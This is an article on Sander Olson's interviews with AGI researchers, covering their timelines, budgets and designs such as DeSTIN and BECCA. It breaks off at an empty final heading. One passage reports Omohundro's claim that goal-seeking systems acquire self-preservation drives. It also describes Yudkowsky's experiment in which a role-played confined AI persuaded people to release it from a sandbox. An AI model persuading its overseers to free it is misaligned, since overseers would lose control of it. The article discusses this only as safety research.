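# Sander Olson's NextBigFuture interviews with artificial general intelligence researchers

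## The interviewer, the blog and the AGI field in 2009

Between 2009 and 2020, Sander Olson published a series of question-and-answer interviews on NextBigFuture, Brian Wang's blog about emerging technology. He interviewed researchers who were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across many kinds of task roughly as well as a person. Olson asked them what they were building, what it would cost and when human-level AI would arrive, and several answered with a year and a sum of money. Forecasts about AI are often vaguer than that, and most of those years have now passed, so readers can compare these forecasts fairly directly with what happened.

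Olson interviewed Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who leads the open-source AGI project OpenCog, more often than any other AGI researcher. The others he interviewed were Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee, the entrepreneur Peter Voss, the roboticist Brandon Rohrer and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

### Olson and NextBigFuture

Little is on record about Olson apart from his interviews. He came to AI from nanotechnology, specifically from the circle of people who believed in molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of objects atom by atom. In 2001 he was already writing to the news site of the Foresight Institute, which promotes the idea, to complain about a special issue of *Scientific American* in which most of the articles were sceptical of molecular manufacturing or hostile to it.

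His early interviews follow from that interest. In *Interview with Robert A. Freitas Jr. Part 1* (Olson and Freitas, 2005), he asked Freitas, a designer of hypothetical medical nanorobots, whether desktop manufacturing could be a reality by 2020 and whether mainstream scientists were beginning to accept that it was feasible. Freitas replied that nanorobots might well arrive in the 2020s. A few months later, Olson interviewed the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group concerned with both the benefits and dangers of molecular manufacturing. They talked mostly about AI. In *Sander Olson Interviews Ray Kurzweil* (Olson, 2006), Olson observed that most technological predictions had been inaccurate and asked what Kurzweil did to improve on them. Kurzweil answered that he gathered data on many industries and fitted mathematical models to the trends,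 while other futurists guessed or assumed that trends were linear. He expected human-level AI at the end of the 2020s.

Olson later interviewed the fusion researcher Richard Nebel for NextBigFuture, as well as Jim Von Ehr, the founder of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, where Freitas had worked. The Foresight Institute's *Zyvex founder Jim Von Ehr* contains an excerpt in which Von Ehr was confident of making simple, block-like objects within five years. Like these interviewees, the AGI researchers had ambitious projects that their colleagues doubted, and Olson asked them the kind of questions he had been asking for years.

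The AGI interviews are as follows.

| Date | Interviewee | Position or project |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2009 | Ben Goertzel | OpenCog |
| October 2009, no later than the 22nd | Itamar Arel | University of Tennessee |
| About the turn of 2010 | Peter Voss | Founder of a company set up to develop AGI |
| Early 2010s, exact date uncertain | Brandon Rohrer | Sandia National Laboratories |
| 7 July 2011 | Steve Omohundro | Omai Systems |
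| 2013 | Ben Goertzel | OpenCog |
| Apparently 2015 | Ben Goertzel | OpenCog |
| 2020 | Ben Goertzel | OpenCog |

Some of these dates come from what readers wrote at the time. The date of the first Goertzel interview comes from a reader's comment on Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight. The Arel interview appeared no later than 22 October 2009, when a blogger responded to it in *The Impossible Optimism of the Quest for AGI* and credited it to Wang instead of Olson.

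### AGI as a field in 2009

The term "artificial general intelligence" was still fairly new in 2009. Voss told an Intel podcast that he had come across a few other people who still wanted to build thinking machines, the original aim of AI research, and that they decided to write a book together. In 2002 he, Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, chose the term for the book's title. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, although Voss describes the 2002 choice as coining the term. The three men's book attached it to a research programme.

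They needed a new name because by the 2000s "AI" mostly meant narrow AI, software for one task or a small family of tasks. Goertzel told Nason (2007), in *Ben Goertzel*, that narrow programs solve "particular, highly specialized types of problems". Kurzweil had given Olson several examples, including programs that detect credit card fraud, read electrocardiograms and route telephone calls. These programs are useful, and some beat people at their task, but a fraud detector cannot learn to read electrocardiograms unless engineers rebuild it. An AGI would learn the second task itself, using what it had learned from the first.

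Researchers who wanted such a system disagreed about how to build one. Some favoured whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. This would require scanning a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, working out how each kind of cell responds to its inputs, and running the resulting model on a very large computer. The appeal of this approach is that nobody needs to understand intelligence first, because a faithful copy of the brain should be intelligent too. Others preferred to design a mind. They would draw up a cognitive architecture, a plan of which memory, learning and reasoning parts a mind needs and how they work together, and then write the software, borrowing from neuroscience as much or as little as seemed helpful.

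Both routes had advocates at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI held in New York in October 2009. The neuroscientist Randal Koene argued that humanity needs whole brain emulation, and Arel argued that a designed AGI could arrive in about ten years. Koene did not persuade the blogger who covered the meeting for Discover, who wondered why one should copy a whole brain when it might be possible to enhance particular mental abilities instead.

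Kurzweil's position is between the two. He told Olson that one must reverse-engineer the brain, meaning learn the principles by which it remembers, reasons and recognises patterns. He said this need not involve copying "every single pattern of every dendrite and ion channel". Omohundro favoured design more than Kurzweil did. In *Next Big Future Interview* (Omohundro, 2011), he granted that simulating the brain's chemistry by brute force would probably work, but thought there were much better ways to produce intelligence on a digital machine.

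The designers disagreed among themselves. Omohundro described the old dispute between "neat" researchers, who followed John McCarthy in building on logic and provable theory, and "scruffy" ones, who followed Marvin Minsky in building on neural models, self-organisation and learning. Omohundro had studied under McCarthy and worked with Minsky, and he wanted to combine the two approaches, using logic to state precisely what is true of the physical world and using learning and probability to handle its complexity.

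Forecasts of emulation can be based on measured quantities. Kurzweil, for example, said that the spatial resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and that by 2020 a single chip would carry out 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second, his figure for one human brain. Such trends may break, and enough computing power does not guarantee a working emulation, but outsiders can check the numbers as they come in. A forecast for a designed architecture is harder to check because it depends on whether the design is right, and before the system exists the main evidence for that is the designer's own confidence. Apart from Omohundro, who offered no date, the people Olson interviewed about AGI were mostly designers forecasting the success of their own designs.

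AGI researchers had very little money, and the field held its first regular conference only in 2008. When Goertzel spoke to Olson the following year, he put adequate funding at $3 million a year, which implies he had less. Two years later, Omohundro explained that researchers work on what they can get paid for, and that most funders were paying for near-term systems based on narrow AI. His explanation has some merit, though a funder could have replied that narrow AI had working products and AGI did not. The shortage also shaped the researchers' forecasts, many of which held only if adequate funding arrived. Such conditional forecasts are legitimate but hard to refute, because if the money never comes, the researcher has not been shown to be wrong.

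Few people expected AGI soon, even among its likely supporters. When Arel asked the audience at the Singularity Summit who thought AGI achievable within ten years, about a fifth raised their hands, by the estimate of The New Atlantis (2009). Arel was surprised that there were so few. *The Impossible Optimism of the Quest for AGI* welcomed young researchers' new approaches and expressed no doubt that AGI was possible, but rejected Arel's ten-year timeline as "almost surreal optimism".

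### What Olson asked, and what he left out

The format hardly changed over the years. Each interview opens with a short introduction to the researcher and the main points, followed by perhaps a dozen questions. Most questions are a sentence or two long, and each answer runs to about a paragraph. The editing was light. In the copy of the Omohundro interview on Omohundro's own site, the answer to a question about self-awareness begins with a paragraph on what his company sells, so a question seems to be missing.

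Five subjects recur in the interviews. Olson asked what progress the researcher had made, and what the project would cost or what the researcher would do with a much larger budget. He also asked for dates and whether existing hardware was good enough. Finally, he asked whether one had to copy the brain, or at least understand it, before building a mind (his eighth question to Arel was about reverse-engineering).

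These are sensible questions, and because Olson kept asking them, readers can compare the answers. He seldom followed up, however. If a researcher said that a few million dollars would be enough, Olson generally moved on to the next subject without asking what the money would buy or which part of the design remained unproved. The interviews are therefore a good record of what researchers believed, but a poor guide to whether they had grounds for it.

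The introductions call for a different sort of caution. Judging by the text that the reader pasted into Centauri Dreams, the introduction to the first Goertzel interview gives an 80% chance of "a sentient AI" within ten years with proper funding. "Sentient" is a doubtful word here because sentience is the capacity to feel, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do, and a machine might have either without the other. Anyone who read only the introduction could think that Goertzel had forecast a conscious machine.

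Olson rarely asked directly how AGI might be dangerous or how people might control it. He did not do so in his interviews with Arel, Voss and Rohrer, or in those with Goertzel in 2009, 2013 and 2020. This is odd, because his interviewees expected human-level AI within a decade or two, which makes its dangers more pressing than if it were a century away.

Omohundro had already raised the question at the AGI field's own 2008 conference, where he argued that systems with goals would tend to acquire drives, such as self-preservation, that their makers never intended. Other interviewers raised it with the same researchers. In October 2010, the podcaster known as Socrates discussed "our chances of surviving" the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly advances beyond human understanding, with Goertzel in *Ben Goertzel on AI and the Singularity* (2010). Luke Muehlhauser, who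 then ran a research institute devoted to AI risk, interviewed Goertzel, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard about AGI. The index page for those interviews, *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (2012), also directed readers to a separate series on risks from AI.

The most likely explanation is that Olson carried over the habits of his nanotechnology interviews. People in that field were still disputing whether the technology could work at all, and an interviewer who sided with the believers would naturally ask about feasibility, money and dates. Freitas, not Olson, raised the subject of danger in their interview. When Olson asked why the Foresight Institute now talked less about molecular assemblers, Freitas mentioned public fears of runaway self-replicating machines, and added that the desktop factories replacing assemblers in the institute's plans could build weapons just as well. The two then discussed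 whether such factories could exist by 2020.

The exception is the Omohundro interview of July 2011, whose subject came almost directly from his published work. Olson asked whether a self-improving system would soon run short of resources. Omohundro thought not. He argued that many schoolchildren can program and need only a little more study to begin making code run faster, so a machine about as clever as a person should manage simple improvements to itself. As it learned to prove harder theorems, it could devise better algorithms, and by modelling physics it could improve its own hardware. Physical law limits how much computation a given quantity of matter can perform, but he expected the drives that worried him to appear long before any system came near that limit, even in badly designed systems.

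Olson then asked whether machines were more likely to go from human level to far beyond it abruptly (a hard takeoff) or over years (a soft takeoff). Omohundro considered both technically possible and preferred a soft takeoff because people would need time to make the moral and social choices involved.

The interview then turned to sandboxing, the practice of running a possibly dangerous program inside a closed simulated environment. After the term was explained, Olson asked a rare follow-up question about whether a sandbox could really limit an intelligent machine's dealings with the outside world. Omohundro answered with an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had played the part of a confined AI and tried to talk human volunteers into releasing him. He succeeded in several of these games, but not all, even though releasing him cost the volunteers real money. A role-playing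 game between two people is weak evidence about machines, but it does show that a sandbox may fail because its operator lets the program out, even if the software works perfectly.

Omohundro's company was taking another approach, using formal methods to set mathematically provable limits on what a system can do. He hoped to use these limited systems to help design more powerful ones, and to have early safe systems help rebuild the world's computing infrastructure, which he called "incredibly insecure". Such a proof covers only what its mathematical description of the system includes. If the description leaves out the person at the keyboard, the weakness that Yudkowsky exploited remains. Olson did not ask about this, but he did ask what Omohundro would do with a multibillion-dollar budget to develop AGI quickly. Omohundro said that speed was not the best initial goal, and that he would first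 spend the money on a plan for bringing such systems safely into society.

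## 2009 and 2010: human-level AI within ten years, given a few million dollars

The first three researchers Olson interviewed were Ben Goertzel in June 2009, Itamar Arel that October and Peter Voss at about the turn of the year. Their designs differed, but they made much the same argument, that the parts of a thinking machine already existed and the remaining work was engineering, which a small team could do fairly soon if it had funding.

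### Goertzel's virtual dog

Goertzel had a working program, the Novamente Cognition Engine, which belonged to a company he had founded in 2001. It controlled a dog in Second Life, an online virtual world that people explore through animated figures. A robot has to identify the objects around it from camera pictures, but a program in a virtual world can look them up because, as Digital Trends explained, the world is in effect a database. The dog therefore tested learning and reasoning but hardly tested perception. HowStuffWorks reported that the company planned to start with pets that became smarter by interacting with their owners, then move on to more complex animals and human figures.

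Goertzel wanted to integrate many methods instead of relying on one. The New Atlantis covered his talk at the Singularity Summit that October, in which he listed several kinds of memory, including procedural memory (how to do things), episodic memory (what has happened) and declarative memory (facts). He proposed to put them all in one knowledge base, a growing network of nodes and links, so that each could help the others. He called this "cognitive synergy".

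*Embodied NLP*, a paper from his team, describes PetBrain, a program for a similar dog. PetBrain ran on OpenCog, the successor to the Novamente engine, and used the dog's situation in its virtual world to work out what an ambiguous sentence meant. For instance, if someone standing near a ball and a tree tells a dog to fetch "it", a program can rule out the tree because a dog can't carry one. The New Atlantis's correspondent was unimpressed by this part of the talk and described ambiguity as "A.I. 101", a problem that researchers had been working on since the field began.

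Goertzel told Olson that the engine could change its own knowledge and strategies but could not rewrite its code. A dog praised for fetching might fetch more often and find better ways to look for the stick, but its learning procedures stayed as the programmers had written them. The engine was therefore not the kind of self-improving system that Omohundro discussed with Olson two years later. Outsiders also had trouble judging how much the dog had learned, because the engine combined reasoning with hard-coded behaviour.

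An obvious alternative to such a design is to combine narrow programs until they cover everything a person can do. Goertzel objected that these programs would not share what they learned, so a program for finding lost shoes would gain nothing from another that had learned to find hidden toys. This seems right, but Goertzel's own engine would have to pass the same test by applying what it had learned as a dog in Second Life to a quite different task. Its tricks there could not show whether it would.

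Goertzel asked for a modest $3 million a year. Novamente had more than twenty staff, according to a profile of him on the Conscious Robots website, but it also had clients such as Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control, and the money would presumably have freed people from client work. With generous funding, Goertzel gave an 80% chance of AGI within ten years. At current funding, he gave 70% within twenty years and 98% within thirty. The blog's introduction, as copied into Centauri Dreams, also gives 80% for the twenty-year forecast, which overstates his confidence of succeeding without the extra money.

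Even Goertzel's actual figures for the unfunded case are bolder than they look. They give AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 98% chance by 2039. So if AGI had not arrived by 2029, he would have been about 93% sure that it would arrive in the next ten years. Two decades of failure would normally be a reason to doubt the design. He may have been counting on faster computers or other people's work, which would make the 93% more reasonable but less informative about his own project.

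At the October summit he went further. He recalled a 2006 talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said he now had seven years left, though he added that the ten years had assumed a real effort. He finished by asking for money and C++ programmers.

### Arel's two-part design

Arel proposed building AGI from two parts. A deep-learning part would infer the state of the world from raw sensory data, and a reinforcement-learning part would map that state to actions. In deep learning, a system learns in layers, each of which combines simple features of the input into more abstract ones. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take from rewards and penalties.

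For the deep-learning part, Arel had a program called the Deep SpatioTemporal Inference Network, or DeSTIN, which Arel, Rose and Coop presented in *DeSTIN* at a 2009 symposium. *Recurrent Online Clustering as a Spatio-Temporal Feature Extractor in DeSTIN* (Young and Arel, 2013) tested a somewhat later version on handwritten digits, which are the easiest example for understanding how the program works.

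The program processes a digit through a window of 16 by 16 pixels, which it moves across the image. The bottom layer has sixteen identical units, called nodes, and each receives its own patch of 4 by 4 pixels. A node stores 32 typical patterns. When a new patch comes in, the node finds the closest pattern and shifts it slightly towards the patch, so the patterns gradually come to resemble common inputs, such as a vertical stroke or a corner. The patches don't need labels. A pattern that is repeatedly not the closest gets a growing advantage in the comparison, because otherwise one that started out too different from the patches would never change.

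The node then works out a belief state, which expresses how well the input fits each pattern. For each pattern *c* it takes the squared difference between input and pattern at every point, divides it by the usual variance at that point, and adds up the results to get a distance *n<sub>c</sub>*. The belief in that pattern is

*b<sub>c</sub>* = (1/*n<sub>c</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (1/*n<sub>k</sub>*)

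where the sum runs over all the node's patterns. The beliefs add up to one, and closer patterns get more of the total. If a node had only three patterns, at distances of 1, 2 and 4, its beliefs would be about 57%, 29% and 14%.

Four nodes in the middle layer do the same with the beliefs of the nodes below them instead of pixels, and a single node at the top does the same with the beliefs of those four. Each node also receives its own previous belief state, which gives it some memory of its recent input. (The 2009 version used tables of how often one state followed another.) The beliefs of all 21 nodes come to 640 numbers, which are DeSTIN's description of what is in the window.

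Young and Arel trained the layers on 15,000 images, then passed the descriptions to eleven ordinary neural networks to identify the digits. The networks got 98.71% right, about as good as other leading methods, so DeSTIN's layers had evidently kept the information needed to tell digits apart. In *Deep Machine Learning with Spatio-Temporal Inference*, a dissertation that Arel supervised, Karnowski (2012) also applied the method to faces and to finding the optic nerve in medical images.

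Reading digits involves no actions, so the example needs a second half. Suppose that a machine sees four digits one after another and must then type them on a keypad, with a reward of 1 if all four are right and nothing otherwise. Its reinforcement-learning part keeps an estimate, for each key in each state, of the reward to come. In Q-learning, a standard method, it corrects the estimate after every press:

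new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the machine learns and γ how much it discounts later rewards. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at zero, the estimate for the last key rises to 0.5 the first time the machine types the whole code correctly. The next time it presses the right third key, the estimate for that key rises to 0.225, although pressing it has never directly earned a reward. Repeating this process eventually passes credit back to the first key.

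All this depends on the description that the deep-learning part supplies. If the belief state no longer contains the first digit when it is time to type it, rewards cannot restore it. In a relevant experiment, Young and Arel showed the clustering program either a certain sequence of ones and zeros or the same sequence with its first element flipped, then had a neural network guess from the belief state which sequence the program had seen. The network's accuracy fell exponentially as the sequences grew longer.

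### Arel's forecast and its critics

Arel expected a "baby" AI in three to five years in one answer, and in three years in another. It would reason like a three-year-old child and show what he himself called "rudimentary sentience". He put the cost at about $10 million, while the blog's introduction gives $10–15 million. He argued that once the baby existed, investors would see that AGI was within reach and money would no longer be a problem, so that by 2019 "we could see AGI equivalent to a human adult". He presented this as a possibility that depended on sufficient funding, but said he was confident about the three-year breakthrough.

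Olson asked Arel whether a petaflop supercomputer, which performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would let him create an AGI immediately. Arel replied that the computing power was readily available and that a "fairly modest cluster of servers" could probably support a rudimentary AGI, since he did not intend to simulate neurons.

Arel had made his case in person at the summit a few weeks earlier, where he demonstrated a program that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones by finding out whether each guess was right. The New Atlantis's correspondent objected that this had little to do with the rewards and punishments Arel had been describing, and that learning algorithms had corrected themselves this way since the 1960s. The objection is a good one, because when there are only two possible answers, a program that learns its guess was wrong also learns which answer was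 right. It therefore avoids the difficulty of the keypad, where a reward arrives late and the machine has to work out which presses earned it. The correspondent saw no evidence in the talk that AGI was near.

*The Impossible Optimism of the Quest for AGI*, the blog post whose writer found Arel's timeline almost surreal, was more favorable about his research. The writer thought Arel had learned a great deal from earlier researchers' mistakes, and noted with interest that he had discussed the body's role in intelligence in a video interview. The post complained that AI researchers generally treated the brain as a black box, estimated its computing power and assumed that a machine of similar power would be intelligent. That criticism does not fit Arel very well, since he had borrowed a specific idea from the cortex and thought modest computing power would be enough.

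Computer scientists outside the AGI circle were more dismissive, though few of them were responding to Arel in particular. Forbes (2009), reporting on the summit, quoted Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley, who said that human-comparable AI was really hard and "we're nowhere close to achieving it". Rabkin was still a student and had not attended the summit, so his opinion is not much of a refutation, but it was probably a common one.

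### Voss and the call centres

Voss told Olson that he planned to fund further research with the profits from call-centre software, which ran on a modified version of his AGI engine. He had already listed a software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange and sold it, then spent years studying intelligence before founding Adaptive AI. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he launched a second company, Smart Action, in 2008 to sell the technology for automating call centres.

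The plan had advantages over waiting for a patron, because telephone callers are unpredictable and a company soon finds out whether they can get what they want from a machine. Its weakness was that it relied on a "modified" system. Voss later said in Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* that hard-coding human knowledge is always quicker and cheaper if one wants good results, so a business drifts away from generality. A customer who wants calls answered does not care whether the software could also learn chess. Good sales might therefore show only that Voss's engineers had made the modifications well. To protect the research from this commercial pressure, he eventually put it in a separate company and funded it from the business.

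Voss also expected early AGI to look like clever narrow AI. This is plausible, since a general system would have to start with a particular job and would at first do it imperfectly. But it makes progress hard to recognise. If an early AGI and a good narrow program behave alike on the telephone, no one can tell from the calls which one a company has built. A better test would be to give the engine an unrelated job and see how much its engineers had to rewrite.

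He was more candid than the others about his grounds for optimism, and called the evidence for short timelines "more indirect than direct". He also rejected Kurzweil's figure of 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second. (Kurzweil had given Olson a figure ten times lower in 2006.) Such figures are estimates of what the brain does, and a researcher who isn't trying to copy the brain has no obvious need to match them. But that researcher also can't know how much computing power a design will need until it works.

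### Was only engineering missing?

The claim that the parts already existed had some support. By 2009, some programs learned features from images, others learned from rewards, and others reasoned. But each worked on a small scale, and the argument depends on them still working when they are enlarged and combined. Arel is less confident about this in his technical writing than in his interview.

In November 2010, a year after the interview, Arel, Rose and Karnowski (2010) reviewed deep learning for an engineering magazine and described the field as still in its infancy. They listed questions that needed immediate attention: how well a given scheme copes with larger inputs, since an image may have millions of dimensions; how to capture short- and long-term dependencies in time efficiently; how to combine sight with the other senses; and how a system should direct its attention when data are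 distorted or missing. They also asked how well the various methods would run on parallel hardware, which casts some doubt on the assurance that a modest cluster would be enough. Building a machine that infers the state of the world would require good answers to most of these questions, and finding them would take research, whatever the budget.

Joining the two parts raises a further difficulty. DeSTIN's nodes learn to group similar inputs without any information about what the machine will be rewarded for, but the right action sometimes depends on a very small detail. A short stroke may be all that separates a 1 from a 7. If the nodes grouped the two together because most of their pixels match, the reinforcement-learning part could not choose the right key. The descriptions did preserve such details in the digit test, but there the task was fixed and the images were simple.

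Shane Legg favoured a similar design and saw the same gap. In a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) argued that the brain looked like a sensible AGI design, with a layered system for perception and action on top of a system for reinforcement learning. He thought that neuroscientists already had a fair understanding of the reinforcement learning. The "really tough nut to crack" was the cortex, which DeSTIN was supposed to replace. Legg agreed with Arel that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle, and guessed that somebody would find adequate algorithms within ten years. He accepted most of Arel's premises but still expected a considerably longer wait for roughly human-level AGI. His most likely date was 2025, his average was 2028, and he put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

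Arel's later wording is also much more guarded than his earlier claim that only $10 million was needed. In *Can't we just talk?*, Rapaport quotes him in 2013 as proposing a fusion of deep learning, reinforcement learning and "a scalable situation inference engine", which "may hold the key to place us on the path to AGI".

### The survey of AGI experts

Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at the AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010) gave a popular account of the results, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011) reported the full study. Eleven of the respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others did research in companies or independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively engaged in AI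 research.

Survey respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science and surpassing human intelligence. For the Turing test, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Goertzel gave an 80% chance within ten years, by about the date for which the median respondent gave 10%. Unlike theirs, his forecast assumed funding, but respondents moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine enormous funding.

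The respondents disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, destinyland's summary on Slashdot, reports that seven expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Elhefnawy, 2010) notes that some others answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman intelligence. Respondents also disagreed about the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the rest. Some thought the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality science, because a machine would have to fake human irrationality and hide its own superiority. It was unclear how hard a Turing test they had in mind. The researchers told respondents who asked to think of a one-hour conversation instead of a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass by using tricks.

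The survey only partly contradicts Olson's interviewees on money. Many respondents said that progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, which contradicts the claim that only engineering remained. But respondents were asked to imagine funding of $100 billion a year (some saw $1 billion because of a typing error), and several feared that so much money would attract administrators and enforce a single approach. They recommended modest grants to a variety of groups. Goertzel's $3 million a year would have fitted that policy very well, and most respondents shared his preference for integrating many methods.

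In a 2010 blog post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, one respondent estimated the cost of such a policy. The respondent thought the right people could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million, but that a government would not know who they were. The respondent therefore proposed that it start many teams on $10–30 million each and move money towards those that did best, at a total cost of $2–4 billion. The starting grants are about what Goertzel and Arel were asking for. The rest of the cost comes from not knowing in advance whose design is right, and designers tend to leave it out of their estimates because each is sure their own design is right.

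The sample was small, and AI Impacts pointed out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably there partly because they think AGI is coming soon. Academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, were much less optimistic at a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. When asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never.

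## 2010 to 2013: slower forecasts, and Goertzel's robot toddler

Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, gave Olson longer dates than Goertzel and Arel had. He hoped for a machine as intelligent as a dog in ten years. He thought human-level AI was possible in twenty years but far less certain, and was prepared to bet on it within fifty. The blog's introduction emphasizes the twenty-year date, although Rohrer hedged it.

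Rohrer's program was called BECCA, short for "brain-emulating cognition and control architecture". He borrowed ideas from psychology and neuroscience but did not try to copy how the brain computes, so despite its name, BECCA is unrelated to whole brain emulation. He told Olson that it could form an association from a single exposure and that it scaled about linearly, so a problem twice as large would need about twice as much computing. His papers describe the program in enough detail to check both claims.

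### How BECCA learns

Rohrer meant BECCA to pursue any goal in any physical surroundings, so he built in as little knowledge as he could. At each time step, the program receives a list of numbers between 0 and 1 from its sensors, along with a reward between −1 and 1, and sends out its actions. It has no information about whether a number comes from a camera, a microphone or a joint. Like Arel's design, it has one part that learns features and another that learns from rewards.

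In *Biologically inspired feature creation for multi-sensory perception*, Rohrer illustrates the need for features with photographs of pepperoni pizza. No single pixel is the same in all of them, so a program has to combine pixels to recognise pizza.

BECCA first sorts its inputs into groups that tend to be active together. Its measure of correlation between two inputs can be stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose a robot has one sensor for nearby walls and another for bumps. A wall is nearby at every bump, but the robot bumps into something only one in ten times that a wall is nearby. BECCA then treats the bump sensor as strongly related to the wall sensor, but the wall sensor as only weakly related to the bump sensor. It starts a group when the correlation between two inputs passes a threshold, and adds other inputs that correlate well enough with the group's members.

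Within a group, BECCA stores each feature as a direction, using a list of numbers that form a vector of length one. Take a group of two inputs whose only feature is (1, 0), meaning that the first input is active and the second is not. If the inputs are now 0.6 and 0.8, they point 53 degrees away from that feature. If the threshold for adding a feature were 30 degrees, BECCA would store (0.6, 0.8) as a new one. If the next inputs are 0.5 and 0.5, they lie only 8 degrees from the new feature, so the program adds nothing. It multiplies each input by the matching number in each feature and adds the results, which gives 0.5 for the old feature and 0.7 for the new one. It keeps the larger result and sets the other to zero. The results it keeps become inputs at the next step, so BECCA can build features out of other features.

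DeSTIN, Arel's program, gave each node a fixed number of patterns and kept adjusting them. BECCA adds features as needed and never changes them afterwards. This makes the features stable, but these versions could not discard useless ones.

The second part of the program keeps a list of causes and effects. At each step it picks out the most prominent feature and records it as the effect of what came just before, namely the last action and a fading memory of recent features. If a similar pair is already on the list, the program adds one to its count. It also learns how much reward to expect, and chooses actions whose likely effects have paid well. In the version that Rohrer (2011), in *An Implemented Architecture for Feature Creation and General Reinforcement Learning*, set out, each remembered effect has the following weight in a prediction:

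weight = log(count + 1) × similarity between the remembered cause and the present situation

This formula supports the claim about single exposures. A pair goes on the list the first time it occurs and affects BECCA's predictions at once. Because of the logarithm, a pair that has occurred a hundred times counts for less than seven times as much as an equally similar pair that has occurred once.

But the program can only associate features that it already has, and it was slow to learn them. In the same paper, Rohrer had BECCA pan a virtual camera along a mural, a white field with a black bar, and rewarded it for looking at the centre. The camera image was only 5 by 5 pixels, but each pixel had a second number for its darkness, and with eight possible movements BECCA had 58 numbers to deal with. It took about 6,000 steps to do reasonably well, by which time its average reward had roughly doubled.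 It spent more than 90% of those steps learning features, mostly waiting for the correlations to rise high enough to start a group. The quick learning that Rohrer described to Olson came only once it had a group, when it learned the features in several steps and the causes and effects in several hundred more.

The claim about scaling is also only partly right. BECCA compares the present situation with every entry on its list of causes, and that work does grow in proportion to the list. But the published method of forming groups tracks the correlation between every pair of inputs, and doubling the inputs roughly quadruples the pairs. The mural task has about 1,650 pairs. A million-pixel image would have about 500 billion, so a robot with high-resolution vision would need some way to skip most of them.

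### From grid worlds to a robot puppy

The best evidence for BECCA's generality is that the same feature creator worked on pictures and sound without modification. Rohrer gave it fragments of photographs, reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, and after 150,000 steps it had formed 1,828 features. Some responded to bright horizontal lines, others to dark vertical ones or to the ends of lines. He then gave it recordings from an Albuquerque radio station, divided into 60 bands of pitch, and it formed 381 features, some of which matched a note together with its overtones. He had not programmed it to look for lines or notes. In that paper, he did not test whether the features helped a robot do anything.

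For that he had a separate series of tasks, which *BECCA* (Rohrer, 2012) lists. He began with a trivial task, improved the program until it performed adequately, checked that it could still do the earlier tasks, and then added a slightly harder one. This guards against tuning a program to one problem at the expense of others, which is the usual way of making progress on a benchmark. "Adequate" was a low bar, though. Rohrer defined it as somewhere between chance and optimal performance and admitted that it was subjective.

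The early tasks involved moving along a row of nine squares and then around a grid of 25. Later, a mobile robot learned to seek out high-contrast or low-contrast views of a laboratory, and another robot learned to cover its camera with its own hand. In *Implementation of an Embodied General Reinforcement Learner on a Serial Link Manipulator*, Malone, Rohrer and colleagues tested how well BECCA adapted to real hardware by having it control a seven-jointed arm. In one task with 50 arm positions, the program did most of its learning in simulation before moving to the arm.

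Rohrer's next goal was a task he called search and retrieve, in which a robot enters any environment and brings back whatever object it has been asked for. He wrote that BECCA "still falls far short of its intended purpose", though nothing built into it ruled out success. But a program with no built-in limit may still need far more time or computing power than anyone can supply.

By March 2015 Rohrer had moved to Microsoft and was still working on BECCA. Rohrer (2015), in *Becca 6 Chase Demo*, presented a simulated robot puppy that learned by trial and error to chase a ball around a room, and was fairly good at it after a couple of weeks. It even had to learn that moving forward would bring it closer to a ball straight ahead. But its sensors supplied the ball's direction and distance, so, like Goertzel's dog in Second Life, it did not have to do most of the work of perception. The code's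 public page, *a general purpose learning agent*, gives BECCA's goal as being a brain for any robot and adds, "It's not there yet, but it's getting closer." The latest change recorded there dates from October 2018, and the next goal was still to connect the program to a standard set of simulated robots, so BECCA was clearly not on course to match a dog by the early 2020s.

### Hall and Robin Hanson

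J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who also wrote about AI, was more optimistic than Rohrer. In an interview from this period, he guessed that AIs would pass through the range of human ability during the 2020s. This kind of forecast is more useful than a single date for "human-level AI", because a machine could overtake some people years before others, and at different times for different tasks.

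The economist Robin Hanson (not the robot designer David Hanson) expected whole brain emulation to reach artificial general intelligence before other approaches. He compared it to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer who doesn't understand the software can still run it by writing an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine. A brain emulation would likewise run a mind that nobody understood. The weak point is the models of the brain's cells. If they omit an important detail, the emulation may not work, and without a theory of how the whole brain thinks, it would be hard to find out why.

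### Goertzel's robot toddler

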